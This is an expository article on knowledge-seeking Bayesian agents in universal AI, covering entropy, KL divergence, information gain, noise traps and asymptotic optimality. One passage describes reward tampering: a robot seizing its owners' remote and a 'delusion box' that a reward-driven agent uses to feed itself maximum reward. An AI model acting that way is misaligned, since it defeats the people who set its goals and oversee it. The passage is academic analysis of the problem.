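# Is knowledge objective for an agent once its model class and prior are fixed?

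## What does it mean to say that an agent's knowledge is objective given its model class and prior?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that holds several hypotheses about its surroundings, gives each a weight, and revises the weights by a fixed rule of probability whenever it observes something. Computer scientists use such agents to study learning and rational choice in the abstract, often assuming unlimited computing power. Since 2011, one line of this work has dealt with *knowledge-seeking agents*, whose only goal is to learn. It led to the claim that once someone has chosen an agent's hypotheses and their starting weights, how much the agent knows is an objective quantity. If that is right, an agent can have a goal that nobody needs to set for it case by case. It would also mean that much about knowledge reduces to arithmetic, which is surprising because philosophers have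 never agreed on how to define knowledge.

### The agent and its beliefs

In the usual set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a *percept*, which is whatever the agent's sensors register. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. The agent never sees the environment's inner state, so it must work out from the history alone what sort of environment it is in. A hypothesis ν about the environment gives the probability of every possible percept after any history and next action.

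The *model class*, M, is the set of hypotheses that the agent considers. The *prior* is the set of weights w(ν) that it gives them before any observation, and these weights sum to one. In the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) allows M to be any countable set and makes one strong assumption, that M contains the true environment. Aslanides also warns against weights of exactly zero. No observation can raise a zero weight, so an agent that starts by ruling out the truth will never accept it, a situation informally called "Bayes Hell".

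To predict the next percept e, the agent averages over its hypotheses. The result is the *mixture*, ξ:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), summed over every ν in M

Here ν(e) is the probability of e if ν is true. When e arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*:

w(ν|e) = w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e)

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one. A hypothesis that assigned the percept zero probability drops to zero weight, which is refutation in the ordinary sense. At the next step, the agent repeats the calculation with the posterior weights in place of w(ν).

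Suppose the agent presses a button and a lamp shows either green or red. The probability of green is 3/4 under hypothesis A and 1/4 under hypothesis B. The agent begins with a weight of 1/2 on each hypothesis, so its mixture gives green a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. After the lamp shows green, the posterior weight of A is (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 1/2 = 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for B. The agent then gives green a probability of 5/8 on the next press.

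Two quantities from information theory can measure a change like this. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the average, over the possible outcomes, of the base-two logarithm of one over the outcome's probability, and it is measured in bits. The agent at the lamp starts with 1 bit of entropy in its beliefs about A and B, has 0.81 bits after the green light, and would have none if it became certain. *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the base-two logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The agent's posterior departs from its prior by 0.19 bits, but the prior departs from the posterior by 0.21 bits. Because the order matters,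 KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

### Why replace reward with knowledge?

Most agents in this literature pursue reward rather than knowledge. Reward is a number that comes with each percept, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. This framework is called reinforcement learning, and its best-known idealised agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a reward-maximiser that considers every computable environment. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Laurent Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because some "teacher" has to define the rewards and, with them, the task. Orseau's alternative is a Bayesian learner like AIXI, but its goal is to explore its whole world optimally, which requires no teacher.

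A capable agent can also fake its rewards. In a talk summary in the seminar report *Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013), Orseau describes a robot whose owners reward and punish it by remote control. He argues that the robot, if it is intelligent, should do everything it can to get the remote. Ring and Orseau (2011) had earlier built a small model of the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where the agent has a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism with which it can rewrite its own inputs. A reward-driven agent will set the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 from then on, at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the reward it expects without using the box. If r is 1/2, for example, any probability above 2/3 is enough.

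Their knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. It benefits only from eliminating hypotheses, and it cannot learn which of the many possible worlds lies behind the box from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it as a theorem. They make the argument first for an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning agent to behave much the same. Orseau made the point more broadly in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He said that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment" because the agent already knows whatever it would plant there. He suspected, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

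### The claim and its origin

Aslanides gives several reasons to study knowledge-seeking agents. They offer a principled way to build an agent that only explores, and they remove the conflict between exploring and exploiting what the agent has already found. They also remove the dependence on arbitrary reward signals. In making this point, Aslanides claims that "up to a choice of model class and prior, 'knowledge' is an objective quantity".

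"Up to a choice of" is a mathematical idiom meaning that the quantity has a definite value once the choice is made but may have a different value under another choice. Aslanides uses the same idiom a few pages earlier, describing Bayesian induction as free of parameters up to the model class and the prior. On the *AIXIjs* companion website, Aslanides adds that these two choices also completely specify how the reward-driven Bayesian agent behaves.

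On this reading, the claim is modest. Two people who agree about M, the prior and what the agent has observed must also agree about the posterior, because it follows from these by multiplication and division. They must then agree about any number that a given formula yields from the prior and posterior. But two teachers can agree about the agent's beliefs and observations and still disagree about how many points an outcome should earn.

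The claim also compares knowledge-seeking agents with reward-driven ones, and this comparison is probably its most defensible part. A reward-driven Bayesian agent needs a model class and a prior too, and the knowledge-seeking agents in the thesis differ from it only in what they maximise. Replacing reward with knowledge therefore removes one external input, and in exchange the designer only has to choose a definition of knowledge. Aslanides notes that there are several distinct definitions for a Bayesian agent.

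Aslanides credits Orseau's 2011 paper with the claim that knowledge is objective once the model class and prior are fixed. The motive is certainly Orseau's, since he describes in the abstract an autonomous agent that needs neither a teacher nor arbitrary rewards. But he doesn't say there that knowledge is objective, or mention a model class or a prior. The same is true of the abstract of the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014).

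Orseau's other texts clearly support one part of the claim, that knowledge depends on the agent's starting assumptions. Ring and Orseau compute knowledge directly from the agent's prior. An agent whose hypotheses are computer programs maximises its knowledge by minimising the total prior weight of the programs that still fit the history. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents a later agent that "works for arbitrary countable classes and priors", so whoever builds it chooses both.

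As for the other part, objectivity, Orseau's closest remark is his comment to MIRI that nobody can fake knowledge by tampering with the environment. That is a different property, because a quantity can be impossible to fake and still depend entirely on the agent's initial beliefs. So the word "objective" is most likely Aslanides's gloss on an argument about autonomy and cheating. The word did not become a fixed part of the theory either. A year later, the survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) introduced the same agents and kept the point about doing without outside rewards, but left the word out.

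The attribution to Orseau is further complicated because "knowledge" changed its meaning between 2011 and 2016. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits Orseau's 2011 paper with the *entropy-seeking* agent, which seeks percepts it cannot predict. It credits the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues with the *information-seeking* agent, which seeks percepts that will help it distinguish between its hypotheses. Orseau conceded to MIRI that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, since otherwise it may mistake noise for information. Aslanides begins from the information-seeking version. So if Orseau did regard knowledge as objective in 2011, he had a different quantity in mind from the one Aslanides defines.

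### If the inputs are arbitrary

A second agent watches the same lamp with the same two hypotheses, but its prior is 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. After the same green light, its weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The first agent now thinks A is three times as likely as B, and the second thinks B is three times as likely as A, though neither made a mistake. The first has become more certain than it was, and the second less. Bayes' rule can't settle which of them has learned more about the lamp, because it only updates the weights each began with. Without a good reason to choose one prior over the other, there is no good reason to prefer either result, and it seems wrong to call a result objective when it depends on numbers that somebody more or less made up. The same complaint applies to the model class, since a third agent might never have considered B at all. Orseau objected to reward because a teacher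 has to supply it, but a designer has to supply the prior, so it is fair to ask what is gained by replacing one with the other.

Aslanides and colleagues call the choice of prior a central issue in Bayesian induction. The 2016 thesis includes a theorem by Leike and Hutter on dogmatic priors. Such a prior gives some weight to every hypothesis, yet it can keep a reward-driven agent on one fixed course of action as long as that course promises more than a small minimum of reward. A defender of knowledge-seeking can reply that a prior is at least open to correction, because each observation revises the agent's weights, whereas nothing the agent observes can show that its teacher's rewards were the wrong ones. The strength of this defence depends on how far the correction goes.

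The value of the claim therefore depends on three questions. The first is what a model class and a prior settle about an agent's knowledge, and what they leave open. The second is whether anyone can justify choosing one class and prior over another, or show that the choice stops mattering with enough evidence. The third is whether the resulting probability counts as knowledge. In ordinary speech nobody can know something false, and if the lamp in fact follows A, the second agent has calculated correctly but ended up three-quarters sure of B, which is false.

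## How can what a Bayesian agent has learned be measured?

Anyone who calls an agent's knowledge an objective quantity needs a formula for it. The literature on knowledge-seeking agents has several formulas, including two that have the same name but can give values with opposite signs for the same observation.

Suppose an agent holds one of two coins. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9, and coin B is fair. The agent knows these figures but not which coin it holds, so its model class contains two hypotheses. It gives A a prior weight of 0.9 and B a prior weight of 0.1. The agent's mixture of the two hypotheses therefore gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and tails a probability of 0.14. The agent tosses the coin once, and it lands tails. By Bayes' rule, the weight of A falls to 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.14 = 0.643, and the weight of B rises to 0.357.

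### Comparing beliefs before and after

One answer is that an agent has learned as much as it has become more certain. The *entropy drop* is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior:

entropy drop = Ent(w) − Ent(w(·|e))

Here Ent stands for entropy, and w(·|e) for the whole set of posterior weights. Aslanides and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, both define "information gain" this way. For the coin, the entropy of the agent's beliefs rises from 0.469 bits to 0.940 bits, so the entropy drop is −0.471 bits. On this measure the agent lost information, because it was nearly sure that it held A and now it is not. That is a strange result if the coin is in fact B, since the agent had been confident of something false and the tails gave it good reason to be less sure.

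Another answer is that an agent has learned as much as its beliefs have changed, in whatever direction. The *belief shift* is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

belief shift = Σ w(ν|e) log [w(ν|e) / w(ν)], summed over every ν in M

All logarithms here are to base two. The tails give 0.643 × log (0.643/0.9) + 0.357 × log (0.357/0.1), which is −0.312 + 0.656 = 0.344 bits. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use this formula in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* and also call the result information gain. They reason that an observation which hardly changes the agent's beliefs can't have been very informative. This toss therefore produced a gain under their definition of information gain and a loss under the other published definition.

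A belief shift is never negative, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent moved toward the truth or away from it. If the coin is A, the unlucky tails moved the agent away from the truth, but the belief shift is still +0.344.

To separate these cases one has to bring in the truth. The *truth gain* is the logarithm of the factor by which the true hypothesis's weight has grown:

truth gain = log [w(μ|e) / w(μ)], where μ is the true hypothesis

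If the coin is B, its weight has grown 3.57 times and the truth gain is +1.837 bits. If the coin is A, the truth gain is −0.485 bits. The agent can't tell which gain it got without knowing which coin it holds, but it can use its new weights to estimate the gain as 0.643 × (−0.485) + 0.357 × 1.837 = 0.344 bits, which equals the belief shift. In general, the belief shift is what the agent, after an observation, expects its truth gain to have been.

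The entropy drop and the belief shift differ in the coin example because its prior is lopsided. When a prior gives every hypothesis in a finite class the same weight, the two measures are equal whatever the agent observes. The agent watching the lamp began with equal weights, so its two measures were equal, at 0.19 bits. If the coin hypotheses had equal priors, observing tails would give 0.350 bits on both measures.

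### Why the three measures agree on average

An agent deciding whether to toss the coin doesn't yet know how it will land, so it can only consider averages. The table gives every case in bits for the agent with priors 0.9 and 0.1.

| Case | Agent's probability | Entropy drop | Belief shift | Truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A, heads | 0.81 | +0.149 | +0.016 | +0.066 |
| Coin A, tails | 0.09 | −0.471 | +0.344 | −0.485 |
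| Coin B, heads | 0.05 | +0.149 | +0.016 | −0.782 |
| Coin B, tails | 0.05 | −0.471 | +0.344 | +1.837 |
| Average if the coin is A | 0.90 | +0.087 | +0.049 | +0.010 |
| Average if the coin is B | 0.10 | −0.161 | +0.180 | +0.527 |
| Average under the agent's beliefs | 1.00 | +0.062 | +0.062 | +0.062 |

The three columns have little in common except that they all end in the same figure, the *expected information gain*. This agreement does not depend on the particular numbers used here.

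The proof is shortest if it starts from the truth gain. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by w(ν) gives

w(ν|e) / w(ν) = ν(e) / ξ(e)

So if ν is the true hypothesis, the truth gain from observing e is log [ν(e)/ξ(e)]. If ν is true, e also occurs with probability ν(e), and the average truth gain over all the percepts that might occur is

Σ ν(e) log [ν(e) / ξ(e)] = KL(ν‖ξ), summed over every percept e

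This is the KL divergence of the hypothesis's predictions from the mixture's. It measures how badly the agent would predict, by its present lights, if ν were true. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it averages once more, using its current weights:

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), summed over every ν in M

For the coin, KL(A‖ξ) is 0.0105 and KL(B‖ξ) is 0.527, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.0105 + 0.1 × 0.527 = 0.062 bits. Most of it comes from B, the unlikely hypothesis, because the mixture's predictions are already close to A's. An agent with equal priors is less sure at the outset and expects to learn more from the same toss. Its two divergences are 0.168 and 0.126, and its expected gain is 0.147 bits.

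The belief shift has the same average as the truth gain. The agent's probability that ν is true and e occurs is w(ν)ν(e), which by Bayes' rule equals ξ(e)w(ν|e). One can therefore average the truth gain over the hypotheses first, using the posterior after e, which gives the belief shift, and then average that over the percepts.

That leaves the entropy drop. Writing out the two definitions and subtracting gives

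belief shift − entropy drop = Σ [w(ν|e) − w(ν)] log [1 / w(ν)], summed over every ν in M

After the tails this difference is 0.815 bits, nearly all of it because the weight of B grew from a small prior value. But the difference averages to zero over all percepts, because the posterior weight of each hypothesis averages to its prior weight. For example, the weight of A goes to 0.942 after heads and 0.643 after tails, and 0.86 × 0.942 + 0.14 × 0.643 = 0.9. This makes sense, because an agent that expected its confidence in A to rise on average would already have grounds to be more confident.

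Aslanides derives the same result directly from the entropy drop, following Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, and the truth gain appears in the derivation as an unnamed intermediate step. In the later survey by Aslanides and colleagues, the identity has w(ν|e) in place of w(ν), which is correct only if e means what the agent had seen before it acted. With the agent's weights after the tails, the sum would be 0.195 bits instead of 0.062. The identity also covers plans of more than one step if e is read as a whole sequence of percepts. Cohen and colleagues prove it for what they call expeditions, plans for the next m actions that allow for every possible response.

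A designer therefore doesn't need to worry about which of the three quantities an agent should maximise. At every point in the agent's life, each available action has the same expected value under all three, so the agent will make the same choices. But this equality depends on averaging under the agent's own beliefs. Someone who knew the coin was B would expect an agent that tosses it to lose 0.161 bits of certainty and gain 0.527 bits of truth on average. The model class and prior are therefore enough to fix how much the agent *expects* to learn, but measuring how much it *has* learned also requires someone to choose one of the three formulas.

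### Rewarding the improbable

The remaining two measures don't compare beliefs at all. They depend only on how improbable the percept was under the mixture:

Shannon = −log ξ(e)

Square = −ξ(e)

Aslanides traces both measures, −log ξ(e) and −ξ(e), to Orseau's first paper on knowledge-seeking. For the tails, they equal 2.837 and −0.14. They are named after their averages. The average of −log ξ(e) is the mixture's entropy, a quantity Claude Shannon introduced, and the average of −ξ(e) is minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

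The idea behind both is that a percept the agent could have predicted has nothing to teach it. The converse is the trouble, since a percept can be unpredictable without teaching anything either. The truth gain shows how far the Shannon measure goes wrong. Because log [ν(e)/ξ(e)] is the difference between −log ξ(e) and −log ν(e), it follows that, when ν is true,

−log ξ(e) = truth gain + [−log ν(e)]

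The last term is the surprise that would remain for someone who already knew which hypothesis was true. No amount of learning about the coin removes it, and it is reasonable to call it noise. If the coin is B, the 2.837 bits of the tails consist of 1.837 bits of truth gain and 1 bit of noise. If the coin is A, there are 3.322 bits of noise, from which the agent's loss of 0.485 must be subtracted. Averaging both sides under the agent's beliefs gives

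Ent(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) Ent(ν), both summed over every ν in M

The entropy of the mixture is the expected information gain plus the average noise within the hypotheses. With equal priors on the two coins, the Shannon measure averages 0.881 bits, of which 0.147 is expected gain and 0.734 is noise. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1, it averages 0.584 bits, of which 0.062 is expected gain.

If every hypothesis is deterministic, each one gives every percept a probability of either 0 or 1, so its entropy is zero. The noise term therefore vanishes, and the Shannon average equals the expected information gain, so the two measures rank actions in the same order. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses were that the coin has two heads and that it has two tails. With equal priors, a toss would have a Shannon average of 1 bit, and the agent would learn 1 bit by finding out which coin it has.

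When hypotheses are noisy, the Shannon average and the expected information gain can rank actions in opposite orders. Suppose the agent with equal priors on A and B can instead toss a third coin, which it knows to be fair. That toss has a Shannon average of 1 bit, more than the 0.881 of the unknown coin, but an expected information gain of zero. An agent that maximises the Shannon measure would choose it. Damaged equipment has a similar effect. If the agent sees the unknown coin only through a display that shows the wrong side one time in ten, the expected gain falls from 0.147 to 0.085 bits, while the Shannon average rises from 0.881 to 0.925. The rankings would match if every available action carried the same average noise, but the set-up does not ensure this.

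Square may not rank actions by expected gain, even when every hypothesis is deterministic, because rare percepts add little to a sum of squares. Suppose one action divides the hypotheses into two groups of equal weight, each predicting a different percept. A second action has seven possible percepts, one with probability 0.7 and six with probability 0.05 each. The expected gain is 1 bit for the first action and 1.657 bits for the second. But Square averages −0.5 for the first and −0.505 for the second, so an agent that maximises Square would pick the less informative action.

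Square always lies between −1 and 0, while −log ξ(e) has no upper limit as ξ(e) approaches zero. This conflicts with Aslanides's general definition, which requires an agent's utility to be bounded. The conflict is mild because an agent plans with the average of −log ξ(e), which is the entropy of the next percept. With a finite number of possible percepts, that entropy can't exceed the logarithm of their number.

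The Shannon measure can also favor an uninformative action even without ordinary noise. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, consider environments that may stop, so that the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one. In their example, an agent gives equal weight to two environments. One action yields a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept identifies the environment. The other yields a percept with probability 0.5, but the percept is the same in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent sums −ξ(e) log ξ(e) over the actual percepts, the informative action scores about 0.432 and the uninformative one 0.5.

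They fix this by rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to one. The informative action then scores 1 bit and the useless one 0. The correction matters for agents that consider all programs, since some programs never produce another output.

### Where the measures come from

This way of measuring learning comes from statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) adapted Shannon's theory to measure what an experiment adds to the experimenter's prior knowledge, which he represented by a prior distribution. The average of this measure over the possible results is the expected information gain above. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, which is very close to the purpose of a knowledge-seeking agent.

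Lindley also used the measure to compare some pairs of experiments without reference to any prior. One such pair is watching the coin directly and watching it through the faulty display. The display can only add errors, so the direct view has the higher expected gain for every prior except one that is already certain. The prior affects only the size of the advantage. For most pairs of experiments, though, the ranking can change with the prior.

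Statisticians have since used the measure widely. In *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) list constructing priors and designing experiments among its applications. They also discuss a similar measure of *predictive* information. Which measure is more relevant depends on whether one wants the agent to learn which hypothesis is true or to predict the next observation. The agent with the coin may become certain that it holds B and still guess wrong half the time.

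Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought expected information gain into reinforcement learning in 1995. Their agent chose actions to learn the statistics of a noisy environment as fast as possible, and in some environments it explored much faster than an agent acting at random. Aslanides connects the Shannon agent with an earlier idea of Schmidhuber's, that a curious learner should gain utility by getting better at compressing its data. The connection seems loose, because measuring improvement requires comparing compression before and after learning, and the Shannon agent's utility, −log ξ(e), doesn't include that comparison.

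The belief shift has a separate history in the study of attention. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed it in the 2000s as a definition of surprise, now usually called *Bayesian surprise*, and tested it against where people look when they watch video. Snow on a detuned television shows why they wanted something other than Shannon's measure. Any particular pattern of snow is extremely improbable, so −log ξ(e) is enormous for every frame. Yet viewers soon lose interest. Once they have recognised the picture as snow, another frame hardly changes their beliefs, so the belief shift is close to zero.

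Orseau and colleagues study an agent that maximises expected information gain and may consider all computable environments, including noisy ones. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information. Given the split above, this is to be expected, because the agent maximises Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), which leaves out the noise term.

### Adding up over many observations

The three before-and-after measures also differ in another way when the agent makes more than one observation. Suppose the coin lands heads three times after the tails. The weight of A falls from 0.9 to 0.643 after the tails, then rises to 0.764, 0.854 and 0.913, so the agent ends up almost where it began. The four belief shifts add up to 0.452 bits, but the belief shift from the first set of weights to the last is only 0.001 bits. The sum is larger because it includes every change in the agent's beliefs, even those that were later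 reversed.

Entropy drops and truth gains each add up exactly to the difference between the start and the end. For the four tosses, the total entropy drop is 0.043 bits, and the total truth gain is +0.021 if the coin is A or −0.201 if it is B. Even the belief shifts add up correctly on average under the agent's beliefs.

This limits how much an agent can expect to learn. Entropy is never negative, so the entropy drops over an agent's lifetime can't add up to more than the entropy of its prior. The agent with equal priors on the two coins can gain at most 1 bit, however long it keeps tossing, and the agent with priors 0.9 and 0.1 can expect to gain at most 0.469 bits. The Shannon measure has no such limit and grows by an average of one bit with every toss of a fair coin.

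### Priors with infinite entropy

The most general agents in this literature use a *universal prior*, which covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short programs. The usual version gives environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on some fixed *universal Turing machine*, a machine that can run any program. This prior has infinite entropy, so the ceiling no longer applies.

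The entropy of a prior is an average, and it can be infinite even though the prior's weights sum to one. Suppose hypotheses numbered n = 2, 3, 4 and so on have weights proportional to 1/(n (log n)²). These weights have a finite sum, so they can be scaled to add up to one. But each hypothesis then contributes an amount roughly proportional to 1/(n log n) to the entropy, and the sum of those terms grows without limit, though very slowly. The universal prior gives each hypothesis at least some fixed fraction of the weight that any computable scheme like this one gives it, so its tail is at least as heavy.

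The logarithm of one over a hypothesis's weight is K(ν), so the entropy is the average program length under the prior, and infinite entropy means that this average is infinite. Leuenberger (2025), in a discussion group post titled *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, finds this troubling. If the expected complexity of our universe is infinite, it is hard to see how the same theory can lead us to expect simple laws. Leuenberger considers whether random noise in simple theories might account for the complexity, but isn't satisfied with that explanation.

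The entropy drop cannot measure what a knowledge-seeking agent has learned. The entropy starts out infinite and stays infinite after any finite run of observations, because infinitely many programs still fit what the agent has seen. The drop is therefore infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The belief shift and the truth gain still work as measures. By Bayes' rule, a percept e can increase a hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of 1/ξ(e), so neither quantity can exceed −log ξ(e), which is finite for any percept the agent thought possible.

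The sum Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) is also finite for any prior if there are finitely many percepts, because it can't exceed the entropy of the next percept. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the value of information-seeking by this sum and only afterwards equates it with the expected entropy drop. For a universal prior, the equation doesn't strictly hold because the entropy drop is undefined, but the definition is sound. Leike and Hutter credit the definition to Orseau and colleagues, whose agent accepts any countable class and prior. It could hardly do so if the entropy drop defined its goal.

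Even if each of these gains is finite, their total over the agent's lifetime may be infinite. If two courses of action are both expected to yield an infinite total, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Leike's thesis avoids this by letting the agent look only a finite number of steps ahead. It mentions that an agent with no such limit could instead discount later gains so that their weighted sum converges, or start from a prior with finite entropy, which Lattimore showed is enough to keep the total finite.

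Cohen and colleagues choose a prior with finite entropy. They replace the weight 2^(−K(ν)) with 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), where ε is any positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to one. The entropy is then finite because each of its terms carries an extra factor of 2^(−εK(ν)), which shrinks faster than K(ν) grows. Their proof uses the finite entropy to limit how much information the agent can gain. Its expected gain must therefore eventually fall towards zero, and so must the probability that it explores.

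The drawback of a positive ε is a stronger preference for short programs. When ε is 0.1, the weight of a hypothesis that needs 100 bits falls by a further factor of about a thousand before rescaling. Any positive ε will work, but the choice of ε affects how much there is to know. The agent's expected lifetime gain has a finite upper bound for any positive ε, however small, but not when ε is zero.

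The truth gain is less sensitive. A hypothesis's weight can't rise above one, so an agent's lifetime truth gain can't exceed the logarithm of one over the truth's initial weight. Under the usual universal prior, this limit is K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the true environment, so the gain is finite in any particular computable world. The infinity arises when the agent averages over all worlds because it doesn't know which one it is in.

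Even where these quantities have definite values, they can be hard to calculate, because K(ν) and the exact weights are uncomputable. Leike and Hutter prove that the expected information gain over a finite lifetime is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right answer, but can't compute how close any given estimate is.

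## Do agents that maximise these measures seek knowledge?

One way to test a definition of knowledge is to work out what an agent that maximises it would do. If the agent does something that nobody would call learning, the definition is flawed. Researchers have studied three such agents, called the Square agent, the Shannon agent and the Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (*KL-KSA*). The first two seek percepts to which their mixture assigns low probability, while KL-KSA maximises expected information gain. The three are otherwise identical Bayesian agents, which plan by adding up the utility they expect over future steps.

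### The noise trap

Suppose an agent is in a maze of 100 tiles, one of which holds a prize. It knows the layout and thinks the prize is equally likely to be on any tile, so it has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits to learn. The prize always appears when the agent steps on the right tile and never on any other. In this maze the Shannon agent explores well. It can be unsure of a percept only where its hypotheses disagree, so every percept it can't predict rules some of them out. Once it has checked a tile, it knows what it would see there, and the tile loses its value.

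Suppose there is a fair coin in the corner where the agent starts. Checking the first tile has a Shannon average of 0.08 bits, because the agent is 99 per cent sure that it will find nothing. Every toss of the coin has an average of 1 bit. No step in the maze can be worth more than that, because the agent can see only one of two things, so the Shannon agent never has a reason to leave the coin. The Square agent also stays, since it expects −0.5 from a toss and −0.98 from a tile.

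For KL-KSA the coin is worth nothing, because all 100 hypotheses give heads the same probability, while the tile is still worth 0.08 bits, so the agent searches the maze. If the coin were instead the unknown one from the previous section, with equal priors, the first toss would be worth 0.147 bits, and an agent looking one step ahead would toss before it searched. Further tosses would be worth less and less as it learned which coin it had, and it would move on. Orseau described similar behaviour when he told MIRI about the new agent, which he thought would not stay too long with one source of information and might return to it after exploring elsewhere.

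### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorems about these agents concern *asymptotic optimality*, which compares an agent's choices with those of a guide who already knows the environment and chooses actions to maximise the agent's utility. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability one, the gap between the value of its choices and the value of the guide's shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero.

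Leike and Hutter state that the Shannon agent and KL-KSA are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and Aslanides states the same for the Square agent. Orseau's original proof holds for a certain class of horizon functions, which set how much weight the agent gives to each future step. Aslanides goes further for KL-KSA, describing it as optimal "in general environments", which would include noisy ones, but Leike and Hutter limit strong optimality to deterministic environments, which is the safer claim to rely on.

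Reward-driven agents have no equally strong guarantee. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can be strongly asymptotically optimal even to within 1/4, where rewards range from 0 to 1. A reward-driven agent may decide that its current course of action is good enough and stop looking for a better one, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent keeps exploring as long as it expects to learn something.

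These theorems measure each agent by its own utility, so they don't test whether the definitions capture knowledge. An agent that maximises the Shannon measure pursues its goal well even in a noisy world, but that goal isn't knowledge. If the guide were told to maximise the same measure, it would also send the agent to the coin and leave it there.

Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An ordinary Bayesian agent is not guaranteed to do this. If it always takes the left-hand corridor, it will learn to predict what it sees there but may stay wrong about the right-hand one forever.

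The formula for expected information gain suggests why KL-KSA does better. The expected gain from any plan is a sum of terms w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), one for each hypothesis. None of them is negative, so the term for the true hypothesis μ can't exceed the total:

KL(μ‖ξ) ≤ expected information gain ÷ w(μ)

If the prior has finite entropy, the expected gain from even the agent's best plan eventually approaches zero. With probability one, the weight of the true hypothesis does not also shrink to zero. The right-hand side therefore falls towards zero for every plan, including those the agent never carries out. For example, if μ has a weight of 0.1 and the best plan has an expected gain of 0.001 bits, the agent's predictions are within 0.01 bits of the true ones for any plan it considers.

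This guarantee covers only predictions, so the agent may still not know which hypothesis is true. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, it makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that emeralds stay green, so no experiment can distinguish the two.

### Traps and environments that end

Seeking knowledge differs from aiming to predict well. Orseau warned MIRI against confusing the two, because an agent that aims to predict well might jump into a trap where it observes the same thing whatever it does, which would make its predictions perfect. Ring and Orseau argue that their prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, would use the delusion box for a similar reason, to feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that maximises information gain has no reason to enter the trap,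 since it would learn nothing once inside. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

An agent can behave this way without being careful. Suppose KL-KSA still has 6.64 bits to learn in the maze when it comes to a door. It thinks the door is equally likely to lead to an empty cell with no way out or to a harmless cupboard. If it goes through now, it will learn 1 bit, but half the time it will then be trapped and learn nothing more, so it expects 1 + 6.64/2 = 4.32 bits. If it searches the maze first and then tries the door, it expects 7.64 bits. A patient agent therefore leaves the door until last and then goes through it.

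Aslanides also argues that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into one. After that, it counts as optimal whatever it does, because no other policy could do better from there. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has explored sensibly.

Environments that may stop cause a different problem for the Shannon agent, even without random percepts. In the two-environment example from Leike and Hutter, the agent that doesn't rescale its mixture prefers the action that teaches it nothing, because it treats uncertainty about whether the environment will continue as something it can learn. If that action yields a percept, the agent's weights don't change. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore keeps choosing the same action until the environment stops, and never finds out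 which environment it was in. Rescaling fixes this problem but not the noise trap.

### The gridworld experiments

In 2013, Orseau and colleagues tried KL-KSA in various toy experiments and reported that it behaved as expected. The fullest published comparison of the three agents is in Aslanides's 2016 thesis and the 2017 survey by Aslanides and colleagues, which use the same software. These are early demonstrations in a very small world.

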